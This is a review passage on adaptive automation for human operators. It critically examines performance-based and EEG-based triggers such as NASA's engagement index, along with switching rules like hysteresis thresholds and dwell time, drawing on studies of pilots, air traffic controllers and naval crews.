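The awareness questions are a limited measure. Participants answered only two of them after the shift in each mission, which may be why Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of automation. The questions covered perception and understanding but did not ask participants to predict what would happen next. They were also yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about 50% right. The manual score of 29.7% is well below that, probably because busy participants left many questions unanswered. Automation may therefore have improved scores partly by giving participants more time to reply, as well as by improving their knowledge of the situation.

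### Why timing cannot explain the adaptive advantage

The procedure used by Parasuraman and colleagues does not support their conclusion that help works better when the system gives it to people who need it, at the time they need it. When the radio task was hard, the software came on for every participant in the adaptive condition, at the same point as in the static condition. The system did not select who got help, so selection cannot explain why people did better.

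Each participant flew four adaptive missions, and the software came on in 60 of the 64 total. It stayed off only when the radio task was easier, for three participants in the first round and one in the second. In the static condition, it came on in all 64 missions. Excluding the participants whose software had stayed off did not change the statistical results. The two conditions therefore gave people nearly the same help at the same time, with the same announcement, but led to different results.

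This could have been predicted from the preliminary experiment, in which average change detection ranged from 9.4% to 43.8%, depending on task difficulty. The 50% criterion was higher than the average in even the easiest condition, so most participants could be expected to fall below it.

The cause of the difference is unknown. It may be chance, or the missions in the two conditions may have differed in some unnoticed way. The lower workload ratings and faster radio responses make chance somewhat less likely, but they came from the same people on the same missions, so they are not independent confirmation. The researchers had also expected adaptive automation to help most when the radio task was hard, but the results did not show this.

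The earlier work makes the result harder to interpret. The "static" condition in the 2009 experiment switched help on for everyone at a fixed time, which is the same kind of rule as the model-based trigger of 1996. In both experiments, then, most people probably received the same treatment whichever trigger the system used. One would therefore expect the two triggers to lead to similar performance, as they did in 1996 but not in 2009.

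Using change detection as both the trigger and the main measure of success is also a problem. The system chose people for help based on four events, and luck has a large effect on such a small sample. If each change is independent, someone who would notice half of all changes in the long run has a 31% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four. That person would receive help they did not need, and would probably score better on the next four changes with or without it.

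In the first round of missions with the easier radio task, the thirteen people who received adaptive help caught up with the three who did not, which Parasuraman and colleagues described as a "leveling" of performance. But people who do unusually well or badly on four events tend to score closer to the average on the next four, so some leveling would occur without any automation. A group of three is too small to show how much.

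Once the software came on, it stayed on until the mission ended, so participants never had to take back target identification. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the system could have detected when they were ready to resume the task, or how much they would have known about the targets if they had resumed it.

Another group of researchers later used a simulation of several unmanned aircraft to test whether a change in automation is itself enough to improve attention. The level of automation changed with performance for some participants and with time for others. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, although the performance-based system changed levels significantly more often. This doesn't prove that the triggers are equally good, but the performance-based system made more shifts for no measurable benefit, which is a disadvantage if operators have to notice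 and understand each one.

### Scoring work that has no known right answer

Performance-based triggers face a more basic difficulty in naval command. A crew must decide whether each aircraft or ship on its display is friendly, neutral or hostile, but nobody on board has an objective record of the correct answers. De Greef and Arciszewski note that many laboratory studies avoid this problem by scoring people on a secondary task. They consider adding an artificial task to real operations unfeasible, so the score has to come from the crew's own work.

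Reaction time can be measured without knowing the right answer, but De Greef and Arciszewski found in their earlier work that it was of limited value as the only trigger. A slow response can come from an overloaded officer or from one deliberately postponing a decision with serious consequences.

Their proposed system assesses every object on the display at the same time as the crew does, stores its conclusions separately, and can then compare the two assessments. If they differ on more and more objects, the crew's picture of the situation may be out of date. The comparison takes place during normal work and requires no artificial faults or extra tasks. However, it measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if the machine misidentifies an airliner as hostile and the officer correctly treats it as neutral, the disagreement counts against the officer.

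De Greef and Arciszewski therefore combine performance with an estimate of how much work the situation creates. The number of objects indicates the volume of information, and their type indicates how complex the situation is. A disagreement is stronger evidence of overload when the display shows forty objects than when it shows four.

They also treat a single oversight differently from a general decline. An officer who is not overloaded can still miss an approaching missile because of a distraction, or because the missile seemed unimportant earlier. The system then handles only that missile, once it comes within a critical distance of the ship. When the officer is temporarily overloaded, the system takes over many objects. A system that relies on a simple performance score doesn't separate these two problems, so it may take over much of an operator's work because of one lapse.

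### When effort hides the problem

Performance can stay the same while workload rises, because people respond to harder work by trying harder. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that bodily measures may indicate high workload even when performance is not poor. A performance-based system does nothing until extra effort is no longer enough and performance falls. The operator then has to deal with a shift of control when they have the least attention to spare.

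In the robotic vehicle experiment, participants' performance in directing the ground vehicle did not differ significantly between the manual, static and adaptive conditions, but their workload ratings fell from 42.5 in the manual condition to 23.8 in the adaptive condition. A system that measured only this performance would have had no basis for helping the people working manually, despite their higher workload.

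Operators can also protect one task at the expense of another, or change how they do a task. In earlier Navy research that Morrison summarises, people performed better on a classification task when a separate tracking task was made faster, while their tracking did not change significantly. The researchers suggested that participants had adopted a different way of steering. In the preliminary robotic vehicle experiment, people identified the drone's targets slightly faster when the radio task was harder (1.48 seconds instead of 1.56), which Parasuraman and colleagues could not explain. In both cases, a system that measured only the task that improved would have rated the operator as coping better just as the total demand increased.

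Performance scores are also a poor guide to whether an operator has too little to do. In one of the papers Morrison collected, Hilburn and colleagues note that when demand is low, people's own reports of their workload are generally a more sensitive measure than their performance. A bored operator may respond correctly to the few events that occur, so the system will detect no problem until the operator misses an unexpected one.

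The time needed to collect a score adds to the delay. The robotic vehicle system waited for four map changes, which took two and a half minutes, half the length of the mission. In the engine-monitoring experiments, the system acted after 40 minutes, although the group's earlier work had found that monitoring was already poor after 20. A designer can shorten the wait by scoring fewer events, but the score then depends more on luck. A stricter criterion would also make the system act sooner, but it would shift tasks for more operators who are still coping.

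## Triggers based on brain and body signals

An operator who supervises automation may press almost no buttons for half an hour, so a performance-based trigger has nothing to measure. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) could not measure controllers' performance because the display under test handled nearly all the traffic by itself and left the controllers so little to do by hand. The researchers expect such measurement to become even harder as automation advances.

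An operator who is doing nothing may be in any of several mental states. According to the NASA report *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002), flight crews who described their own mistakes to a safety database often mentioned boredom and lapses in attention, frequently without being tired. Others said they had been too absorbed or preoccupied before the error. A system can measure brain and body signals whether or not the operator acts, so it might use them to detect such states before a mistake happens.

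### From a raw signal to a shift of control

For these triggers, researchers have mostly used the electroencephalogram (EEG). Mehta and Parasuraman (2013) explain in *Neuroergonomics* that electrodes on the scalp record the summed electrical activity of large clusters of neurons as differences in voltage. EEG tracks changes in brain activity within milliseconds but locates them only roughly. Software then measures the signal's power in frequency bands including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30).

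In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) describe every step from recording brain signals to shifting control. They recorded EEG from air traffic control students with nine electrodes and filtered out frequencies below 1 and above 30 cycles per second. Blinks produce voltages that overlap with the theta band, so the software used a forehead electrode to estimate each blink's signal and subtract it from the other channels. It then cut the EEG into overlapping two-second pieces and discarded any in which the voltage was too large, or changed too abruptly, to have come from the brain.

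The system also had to learn what high workload looked like in each student. Before the test, everyone handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software measured theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back, and adjusted the limits of the bands to the person's own alpha peak, because this differs between people. A classifier selected the measurements that best separated easy from hard traffic and gave each one a weight. During the test, it calculated

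*y*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*t*) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the power in measurement *i* at time *t*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. The average of *y* over 30 seconds was the student's workload index. When it rose above a personal threshold, the system switched on a set of aids, and when it fell below the threshold, the system switched them off.

The 30-second average was a compromise, since a shorter one would have reacted sooner but switched the aids on and off too often. On the calibration data, the classifier correctly distinguished easy from hard traffic about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging should remove some of the errors, but such a system will still sometimes help people who do not need it, and how much that matters depends on the switching rule.

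Signals from other sensors need similar processing. Software finds the sharp peak in each heartbeat, then calculates the heart rate and how much the interval between beats varies. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reviews two driving studies in which this variability was lower on the more demanding stretch of road. Pupils widen with mental effort, as in the air traffic research described earlier. Both signals can also change for reasons other than mental work, since exercise raises the heart rate and dim light widens the pupils.

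Unlike other brain and body signals, gaze shows what the operator is looking at. An eye tracker finds where on the screen the operator is looking, and software matches that point to an object. In one mode of the system built by Di Flumeri and colleagues, the display highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles without the controller looking at it. This addresses a specific gap in the controller's knowledge, which a general measure of effort cannot identify.

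### The NASA engagement index

The best-known brain-based trigger comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of combining the EEG bands and found that one reflected engagement best:

engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Beta activity tends to increase when people are alert, while alpha and theta activity tend to increase when they are drowsy. The index divides beta power by the sum of alpha and theta power. If beta makes up 30% of the power in the three bands, the index is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If beta falls to 20%, the index drops to 0.25. Later versions multiply the result by 20, which changes only the scale.

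Freeman (1995) describes the control loop in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, a report to NASA. In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the computer runs every task except tracking, which alternates between the computer and the participant. The computer calculates the engagement index over a 40-second window and updates it every two seconds. When the index is falling, the computer hands tracking to the participant, who steers with a joystick. Steering should make the participant more engaged, so the index rises and the computer takes over tracking again. Watching the computer track should then lower the index, which restarts the cycle. Engineers call this negative feedback because the system counteracts each change, as a thermostat does.

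To check that the index measured engagement, the NASA researchers also reversed the loop. In this condition, called positive feedback, the computer took over the tracking when the index fell and returned it to the operator when the index rose. An operator whose attention was drifting therefore had less to do and should have drifted further, while an engaged operator kept steering. If the index measures engagement, the reversed loop should switch less often than the normal one, with longer spells of manual or automatic control. If the index is unrelated to engagement, reversing the loop should make little difference.

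Pope and colleagues chose their formula because it gave the strongest contrast between the two conditions. But Freeman points out that they tested only six people and reported only how often the task switched. Freeman repeated the test with 36 people, each using one of three indices, over three 16-minute periods that alternated between normal and reversed feedback every four minutes. Only the beta/(alpha + theta) index consistently produced more switches under normal feedback. It did so in all three periods, so neither practice nor fatigue seems to explain the effect.

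Average tracking error was also 8% lower under normal feedback than under reversed feedback (11.07 compared with 12.03). However, Freeman had performance data from only 18 of the participants. The improvement also did not differ significantly between the three indices, even though two of them had not produced the expected pattern of switching, so it is hard to credit the better tracking to the index itself.

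The first version of the loop was also flawed because it responded to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. Prinzel and colleagues explain that the computer could take over the task from someone far below their normal engagement because the index had just risen a little. Later versions compared the index with the person's baseline.

### Whether the timing of the shifts mattered

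Normal feedback produced more switches than reversed feedback, so people may have tracked better simply because frequent changes kept them alert. Prinzel and colleagues tested this with 36 participants in three groups. In the first group, each person's EEG controlled when the tracking task switched. In the second, each person received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, a method called *yoking*. The third group received comparable sequences in random order.

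The EEG-controlled group had significantly lower tracking error than either of the other groups. They also reported lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Participants also listened for rare tones. The brain's response to such tones usually weakens when another task uses more of a person's capacity. This response was larger in the EEG-controlled group, which suggests that they had more capacity to spare.

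This experiment provides better evidence for measuring the operator than the performance-based experiments of the 1990s, in which nearly everyone probably received the same manual practice. The yoked participants received the same shifts, but timed for someone else, and did worse. The benefit may still depend on workload. An earlier experiment in the same line of research found that adaptive allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and made it worse in between.

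### Engagement without awareness

The NASA experiments described so far measured engagement, tracking and workload, but not what people knew about the situation. Prinzel distinguishes three aspects of attention: how widely it is spread, how intense it is, and what it selects. The engagement index mainly reflects intensity. A pilot absorbed in a minor fault may have a high index and still fail to notice that the aircraft is descending.

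Workload does not determine awareness. An air traffic controller with twenty aircraft may be working hard and still know where all of them are going, while a controller with five may be relaxed because they have overlooked a conflict. Automation triggered by high workload might save the first controller effort without improving their awareness, and it would not activate for the second, whose workload is low.

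EEG bands can also mean different things in different settings. Aricò and colleagues treat frontal theta as a sign of high workload, whereas research on vigilance, the ability to stay attentive over time, links more theta to drowsiness. More theta lowers the engagement index, which could cause a system using the index to give an overloaded person more work. NASA's electrodes were at the top and back of the head, where frontal theta should have less influence, but the risk is still a reason to calibrate a system for the state it has to detect.

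One experiment from the same line of research did measure awareness. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues surrounded the usual tasks with extra instruments, such as an oil pressure gauge. After each of three 15-minute trials, the screen went blank and participants reported the last values on five of the instruments. The researchers analysed 36 students, half of whom controlled the switching of the tracking task through their EEG. The other half were yoked to them. (A second experiment let operators switch the automation themselves.)

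The EEG-controlled group recalled 68% of the values and the yoked group recalled 61%, but the difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, fault detection or workload, so this experiment did not replicate the tracking benefit. Participants had more to do than those in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, who only tracked and listened for tones, so help with tracking may have made less difference to the job as a whole.

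Before the experiment, Bailey and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on how readily they trust automated devices. Those who scored high for "complacency potential" recalled about 55% of the values overall, compared with 73% for the others. This gap appeared in the yoked group but not in the EEG-controlled group, so the researchers suggested that a brain-based system could protect the awareness of people prone to complacency.

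That would be a valuable benefit, but the evidence for it is weak. Each combination of group and attitude had only about nine people. The complacent participants in the yoked group did significantly worse than the less complacent participants in both groups. The most important comparison, however, is with the complacent participants in the EEG-controlled group, and the researchers do not report a significant difference there. The test also covered only perception, the first level of awareness.

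### Helping air traffic controllers when workload is high

A system that responds to the operator's state can adjust the information the operator receives without taking over a whole task. *The Communications Scheduler* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that reschedules incoming messages and aims to improve both message comprehension and situation awareness. Aricò and colleagues changed the radar display when a student controller's workload index was high. The display then showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and drew a shrinking box around any aircraft at risk of collision.

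The participants were twelve students near the end of three years of training at France's national civil aviation school. Each worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aids available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The analysis excluded the five-minute transition between them.

The system switched on the aids significantly more often in heavy traffic. The EEG workload index rose significantly from light to heavy traffic only when students worked without the aids, and in heavy traffic it was significantly lower with them. Students also used the interface faster when the aids were available, according to a combined score based on seven actions, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector.

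The students' own workload ratings, measured with the NASA-TLX, were not significantly lower with the aids (*p* = 0.068, when the usual limit is 0.05), although the article's discussion treats them as confirming the reduction in workload. The ratings covered the whole scenario, including the light traffic, which may have diluted any effect. The main evidence of lower workload is therefore the EEG index, which also controlled the aids.

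Aricò and colleagues did not measure awareness. This is a serious gap because the aids hide aircraft and suppress alerts, which makes the display easier to read but also removes information. A controller might respond faster to what is on the screen but know less about an aircraft just outside the sector. The experiment also had no condition in which the aids were always on or came on at random, so it does not show that the EEG trigger worked better than a simpler one, such as switching the aids on when traffic became heavy.

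### Giving work back when vigilance is low

Di Flumeri and colleagues used EEG for the opposite purpose, to return work to controllers whose attention was fading. Their fourteen participants were professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service, with an average age of 45. They supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. At the high level of automation, the system accepted incoming aircraft and resolved conflicts by itself.

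In one scenario, the automation stayed at this level throughout. In the other, the system checked every five minutes whether the controller's vigilance had been mostly low. If so, it reduced the automation, and the controller had to accept each aircraft by hand and deal with conflicts that the display highlighted. The sector also became larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen. Once vigilance recovered, the system restored the high level of automation.

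| Measure | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average EEG vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the first two rows are significant. The researchers did not test the third because they had too few participants. The difference in workload was not significant, and controllers did not report significantly less mind wandering with adaptive automation.

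The way the researchers trained the classifier makes the vigilance score harder to interpret. They had each controller watch automated traffic for 15 minutes, and labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. Attention tends to fade over such a period, and two questions in the first five minutes helped to keep controllers alert. But the classifier could also have learned other differences between the beginning and end of a session. Once controllers were working by hand, their EEG may have resembled the early period partly because they were answering questions and making decisions, regardless of how alert they were.

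Eye movements provide some independent support. Controllers looked at new aircraft significantly sooner in the adaptive scenario. They may have been more vigilant, but they also had more reason to look, because they had to accept new aircraft by hand whenever the automation level was low. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second (4.3 instead of 4.6). The researchers interpret this as more careful looking, but they could just as easily have interpreted more fixations as active monitoring.

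Like Aricò and colleagues, this team did not measure awareness. They used questions about traffic to re-engage the controllers and did not score the answers. They also did not measure performance, although the abstract lists it among the results that confirm the benefit. They acknowledge that a scenario with randomly timed changes would be needed to show whether the EEG trigger mattered. Any period of manual work might have slowed the decline in vigilance, just as scheduled returns of the engine task to manual control improved monitoring in the 1996 experiment.

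### Predicting awareness directly

A more direct approach is to train a model on awareness itself. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* reports a study in which 31 people worked on a modified version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for 24 minutes. The simulation stopped twelve times, at unpredictable moments, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A projection question might ask whether a fuel tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

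Participants wore sensors that recorded EEG, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers used these signals to predict each person's scores, adjusted for question difficulty. They measured accuracy with Q², the share of the variation in new scores that a model predicts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

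| Awareness score | One model with all sensors | Six separate sensor models combined | EEG and eye tracking combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals carry some information about awareness, but even the best model explained less than half the variation in total scores. Comprehension was the hardest level of awareness to predict with a single model, though combining separate predictions from each sensor helped. EEG and eye tracking were the most useful signals. Together they had the highest Q² for total awareness, although their average error was slightly larger than with all six sensors.

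To test the models, the researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. They also trained 50 sets of models on shuffled scores, and none did as well as the models trained on the real scores. This makes it unlikely that the method only found patterns in noise.

The five-part test does not show that the models would work for a new person, because every participant's data appeared in all five parts. A model could have done fairly well by recognising the signals of people who generally scored high or low. Each score was also an average over three successive trials, so neighbouring scores shared two-thirds of their questions, and some of the same answers may have influenced both training and testing. When choosing a model, the researchers checked how well it predicted participants left out of the fitting,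 but the accuracy figures in the table come from the five-part test.

A continuous estimate of awareness could let a system respond more precisely than a workload trigger does. The system might add alerts if perception is poor, combine information if comprehension is poor, or show a forecast if projection is poor. It might also return tasks to the operator when awareness begins to slip, but take them over when awareness is dangerously low. The 2025 models analysed recorded data and did not control any automation. The researchers think the models may not yet be useful for real-time intervention, and do not know how accurate the predictions must be to help a person and a machine work together.

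### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Movement interferes with EEG because muscles produce much stronger electrical signals than the brain. The electrodes in the 2025 experiment needed gel and often took longer to attach than any other sensor. They were also so sensitive to movement that the researchers doubt they would suit an operator who cannot sit still at a workstation. Mehta and Parasuraman describe wireless caps with dry electrodes, which need less preparation and free the wearer from cables.

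These signals are easier to use in seated work. In the study by Aricò and colleagues, the students talked and moved as they would in a normal shift, and the system could still tell light traffic from heavy. But software that discards contaminated signal has less data when the operator is moving and talking most, which is likely to be during an emergency.

Calibration also takes time. Aricò and colleagues needed six minutes of traffic from each person, Di Flumeri and colleagues 15, and Bailey and colleagues took a baseline over a 20-minute practice session. This is acceptable in an experiment but awkward at the start of every shift. A model that worked for everyone would avoid individual calibration, but people differ in their brain rhythms and in how they keep track of a situation, and the researchers who predicted awareness in 2025 think models may need tuning to each person.

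A personal calibration may also not last. Di Flumeri and colleagues calibrated their system in the same session as the test, so their results do not show whether the settings would still work the next day, if the controller had slept badly or the electrodes had moved slightly. A system calibrated on one kind of difficulty may not recognise another. For example, a classifier trained on light and heavy traffic may fail to detect the strain on a controller who has only three aircraft, one of them with a failing engine.

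## The rule that decides when to switch

Even an accurate estimate of workload does not settle when a task should change hands. The system also needs a switching rule to turn a stream of estimates into occasional shifts. A typical rule has four settings:

- the averaging window, which is the period over which the system averages its estimates
- the invocation threshold, at which the automation comes on
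- the revocation threshold, at which it goes off and the operator gets the task back
- the minimum time between shifts, or *dwell time*

Researchers have paid far more attention to what a system should measure than to these settings. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* that only a few studies mention how designers chose a threshold.

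### Why a single threshold makes the aid switch on and off

Suppose an operator's workload on a set of tasks is 70 units by hand and 50 with an automated aid, and the designer has set a single threshold of 60 for switching the aid on and off. The system measures 70 and switches the aid on. At the next check it measures 50 and switches the aid off, which brings the workload back to 70, so the aid comes on again at the check after that. The aid keeps switching even though the tasks have not changed, because its own effect on workload moves the measurement across the threshold.

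Two thresholds can prevent this. If the aid comes on at 65 or above and goes off only below 45, a reading of 70 switches it on and a later reading of 50 leaves it on. Control engineers call such a gap *hysteresis*. US Army researchers used an upper and a lower workload limit in an experiment with pilots.

The necessary size of the gap follows from the amount of work the aid removes. Let *W* be the workload by hand, *r* the reduction from the aid, *U* the invocation threshold and *L* the revocation threshold. The aid comes on when *W* reaches *U*, and the workload then drops to *W* − *r*. The aid stays on only if this is at least *L*. The most difficult case is a workload that has only just reached *U*, so the designer needs *U* − *r* ≥ *L*, or

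*U* − *L* ≥ *r*

The gap must therefore be at least as large as the workload the aid removes. In the example, both are 20.

The drawback is that the operator stays out of the task longer. With one threshold, the operator got the task back at every second check, whereas with two, the machine keeps it as long as the demand stays at 70. A gap of exactly 20 also leaves no margin for error, because small mistakes in the estimate could still make the aid switch repeatedly when the demand is close to 65. Lowering the revocation threshold to 35 would provide a margin, but the operator would then get the task back only when the demand of doing it by hand was below 55. At a demand of 60, the task would stay with whichever of the two already had it.

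In practice, *r* is hard to know in advance. An operator who keeps checking the aid's work saves less effort than one who doesn't. The air traffic control system built by Aricò and colleagues had only one threshold per person, and its aids lowered the same EEG index that controlled them, so it could oscillate in this way. It relied on a 30-second average to limit switching.

Averaging slows the cycle but does not stop it. In the example with a single threshold of 60, a 30-second average would make the aid switch about every 15 seconds, once new readings fill half the window. Averaging also delays the aid when demand rises. If demand jumps from 40 to 70, a 30-second average takes 25 seconds to reach an invocation threshold of 65.

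A minimum dwell time directly limits the number of shifts. But with a dwell time of 30 seconds and a single threshold, the aid would still switch on or off every 30 seconds for as long as the demand lasted. The delay would also apply to real changes, so an operator who became overloaded five seconds after taking a task back would wait another 25 seconds for help.

Repeated switching is sometimes intended rather than a fault. NASA's researchers designed their engagement loop to keep passing the tracking task between the operator and the automation, but there is no such reason to keep switching in a system meant to relieve overload.

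### How often a shift would be unwarranted

Even well-chosen thresholds cannot correct a wrong estimate. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector recognises 80% of the overloaded moments (its sensitivity) and correctly reports no overload in 80% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 checks, it detects 80 of the 100 overloads but also wrongly reports overload in 180 of the other 900 checks. Only 80 of its 260 reports of overload, or about 31%, are correct.

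The detector is right 80% of the time, but most of its detections are false because overload is rare. If the operator were overloaded 30% of the time, 63% of detections would be correct. Raising the threshold also increases the share of correct detections. If this reduced sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 95%, 57% of detections would be correct, but the detector would miss 40 of the 100 overloaded moments instead of 20.

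Frequent unwarranted shifts would make the system hard to predict. Operators can learn to anticipate a shift by linking it to something they notice, such as a rush of work. But if about seven in ten shifts to automation come when the work is manageable, operators can no longer assume during a quiet spell that they still have the task. They have to check a display, which adds to their monitoring.

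In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a report to NASA, Montgomery (2001) warns that systems that switch modes based on live measurements of the operator's performance or body can cycle rapidly between modes, which makes operators less aware of the current mode.

### Experiments on how often to switch

The simplest way to study switching frequency is to switch control at fixed intervals, regardless of the operator's state. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Pilots managed fuel and monitored a system by hand throughout. They worked for five minutes in each of nine conditions, which combined the three cycle times with three levels of tracking difficulty.

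IJtsma and colleagues report that research on fixed switching cycles, including earlier work by the same team, shows that more frequent switching improves performance but also raises workload ratings. *SAHRTA* (2020), a paper on human-robot teams, calls the best frequency an open question. Frequent switching may create a "yo-yo effect" that increases workload, while infrequent switching may not improve performance. Studies that use fixed cycles probably underestimate how much frequent switching burdens people, since people can learn the rhythm.

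How often an adaptive system switches control also depends on the signal that triggers the switch. Lagu's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared a performance trigger with a heart-rate trigger. Each trigger controlled either complete reallocation, which moves the whole task, or partial transformation, which changes part of the task to make it easier. People made fewer errors with adaptive allocation than without it. But the heart-rate trigger combined with partial transformation led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other.

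The effect of the trigger therefore depended on how the system responded. According to Le Blanc and Oxstrand, a study by Lagu and two colleagues found that performance was best when heart-rate variability was the trigger and reallocation was complete. The advantage of complete reallocation fits the dissertation, but a general advantage for the heart-rate trigger does not.

*Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types* (2013), the journal article on this work, reports an average improvement of 6% on the primary task and none on the secondary task. It also reports many more reallocations with the heart-rate trigger than with the performance trigger. The number of reallocations depends on the threshold as well as the signal, so a less sensitive heart-rate threshold might have produced fewer.

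Lagu also tested whether the level of automation would stabilise as the person and the system adjusted to each other. It was still changing after 30 minutes. According to the journal article, this suggests that adaptive allocation remains relevant over longer periods. But the rule could also have been oscillating, like the aid with the single threshold. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the shifts followed real changes in demand.

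### Experiments on the criterion and the invocation threshold

Montgomery varied the performance criterion. In the first experiment, 17 students kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels, reset four gauges when they rose too high, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. In some conditions, the switch depended only on how well the student controlled the reservoirs, and in others it also depended on performance on a secondary task. The computer either took over the gauges and gave them back, or took them over and let the student decide when to take them back. In another condition, the student decided every switch.

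Performance on the reservoirs was similar under all the rules. Overall performance was best under the joint criterion when students decided when to take the gauges back, but this depended on leaving the gauges to the computer much of the time. When the computer started the shifts, students made proportionally more accidental responses to gauges it was running, especially when it started shifts in both directions.

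In a second experiment, Montgomery compared an absolute threshold with a rule that required performance to keep changing after it had passed the threshold. The stricter rule improved performance with less reliance on automation. Performance on the secondary task was slightly worse, but there was some evidence of fewer accidental responses. Like an averaging window, this rule makes a brief lapse less likely to trigger a switch.

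Most triggers respond only once workload has risen. IJtsma and colleagues tried to act earlier by detecting decisions that would create more work later. In their experiment, 18 students and staff at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, used heading changes to keep simulated aircraft apart, with about eleven in the sector at a time. When a participant resolved one conflict but created another, the system usually counted the decision as "self-complicating". After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, it suggested solutions for 30 seconds. If the participant did not respond to a suggestion within 15 seconds, the system carried it out automatically.

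With the lowest threshold, this help was on 24% of the time. Participants created significantly fewer new conflicts than with the highest threshold or with no help, and received fewer warnings that aircraft were about to come too close than in any other condition. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. With more help, participants rated mental demand slightly lower but effort and frustration slightly higher.

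Some of the frustration came from help that participants did not need. They often deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses, intending to turn one again later. The system had no information about this plan, so it treated an intermediate step as a mistake. A higher threshold would interrupt such plans less often, but it would also let more real conflicts build up. IJtsma and colleagues expect frustration to be worse among professional controllers, who probably have more elaborate plans.

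### A simulation of invocation and revocation

The Delft experiment varied only the invocation threshold. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, also varied the revocation rule, using a computer simulation. The simulated operator watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved, and watched video from an unmanned vehicle for enemy soldiers and armed civilians. The model gave each action a workload score and added to the total when actions interfered. Its average scores for twelve conditions correlated closely (0.93) with ratings from people who had done the same tasks.

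The aid took over the map when workload reached the invocation threshold. Results were similar for thresholds from 10 to 24 and for thresholds from 25 to 40, but they differed clearly between 24 and 25. In the busiest condition, average workload was 16.63 with a threshold of 24 and 18.75 with a threshold of 25. This is probably because simulated workload jumps between a limited number of totals as actions start and finish, so changing the threshold matters only when the change crosses a common total. A designer therefore can't assume that a slight change to the threshold will have little effect.

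Rusnock then kept the invocation threshold at 24 and compared two ways of returning the map. Under the duration rule, the aid stayed on for 1 to 30 seconds before the system checked whether workload was below 24. Under the threshold rule, the system checked ten times a second and switched the aid off as soon as workload fell below a set value between 5 and 24.

| Rule for returning the map | Average workload, moderate demand | Average workload, busiest condition |
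|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14.27 | 20.55 |
| When workload is below 24 | 11.63 | 16.47 |
| When workload is below 5 | 9.71 | 13.06 |
| After at least 1 second | 8.94 | 12.97 |
| After at least 5 seconds | 6.83 | 11.68 |
| After at least 30 seconds | 4.98 | 10.47 |

The duration rule reduced workload more in every condition. Most of the reduction came from lengthening the period to about ten seconds, and longer periods added little. Revocation thresholds from 10 to 22 produced almost identical workload. The model had no averaging window, so even a brief lull between actions may have been enough to return the map.

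Rusnock concluded that the duration rule is better for reducing workload and the threshold rule for maintaining awareness. Rusnock measured awareness by the share of map changes that operators identified and the share of time they spent watching the map. Neither measure counted anything operators might have noticed while the aid was on, so both tend to fall as the aid does more. The result therefore shows that operators have more contact with a task if they get it back sooner, but not that they understand the situation better. A fairer comparison of the two rules would keep the total time under automation equal.

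The simulation also left out the drawbacks of shifting control. The operator had no workload from the map while the aid was on, not even from checking it, and the outcome measures did not include the number of shifts. An aid that comes on for one second may reduce simulated workload but would probably confuse a real person. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Adaptive Automation Revoking Strategies on Cognitive Workload* (Rusnock and Geiger, 2017) is a journal version of the study.

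### Combining several kinds of evidence

Hybrid triggers use more than one kind of evidence to decide whether to shift control. Whether they reduce false shifts or late ones depends on how the system combines the evidence. Suppose the system has two detectors like the one described earlier, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, that their errors are independent, and that overload is again present 10% of the time.

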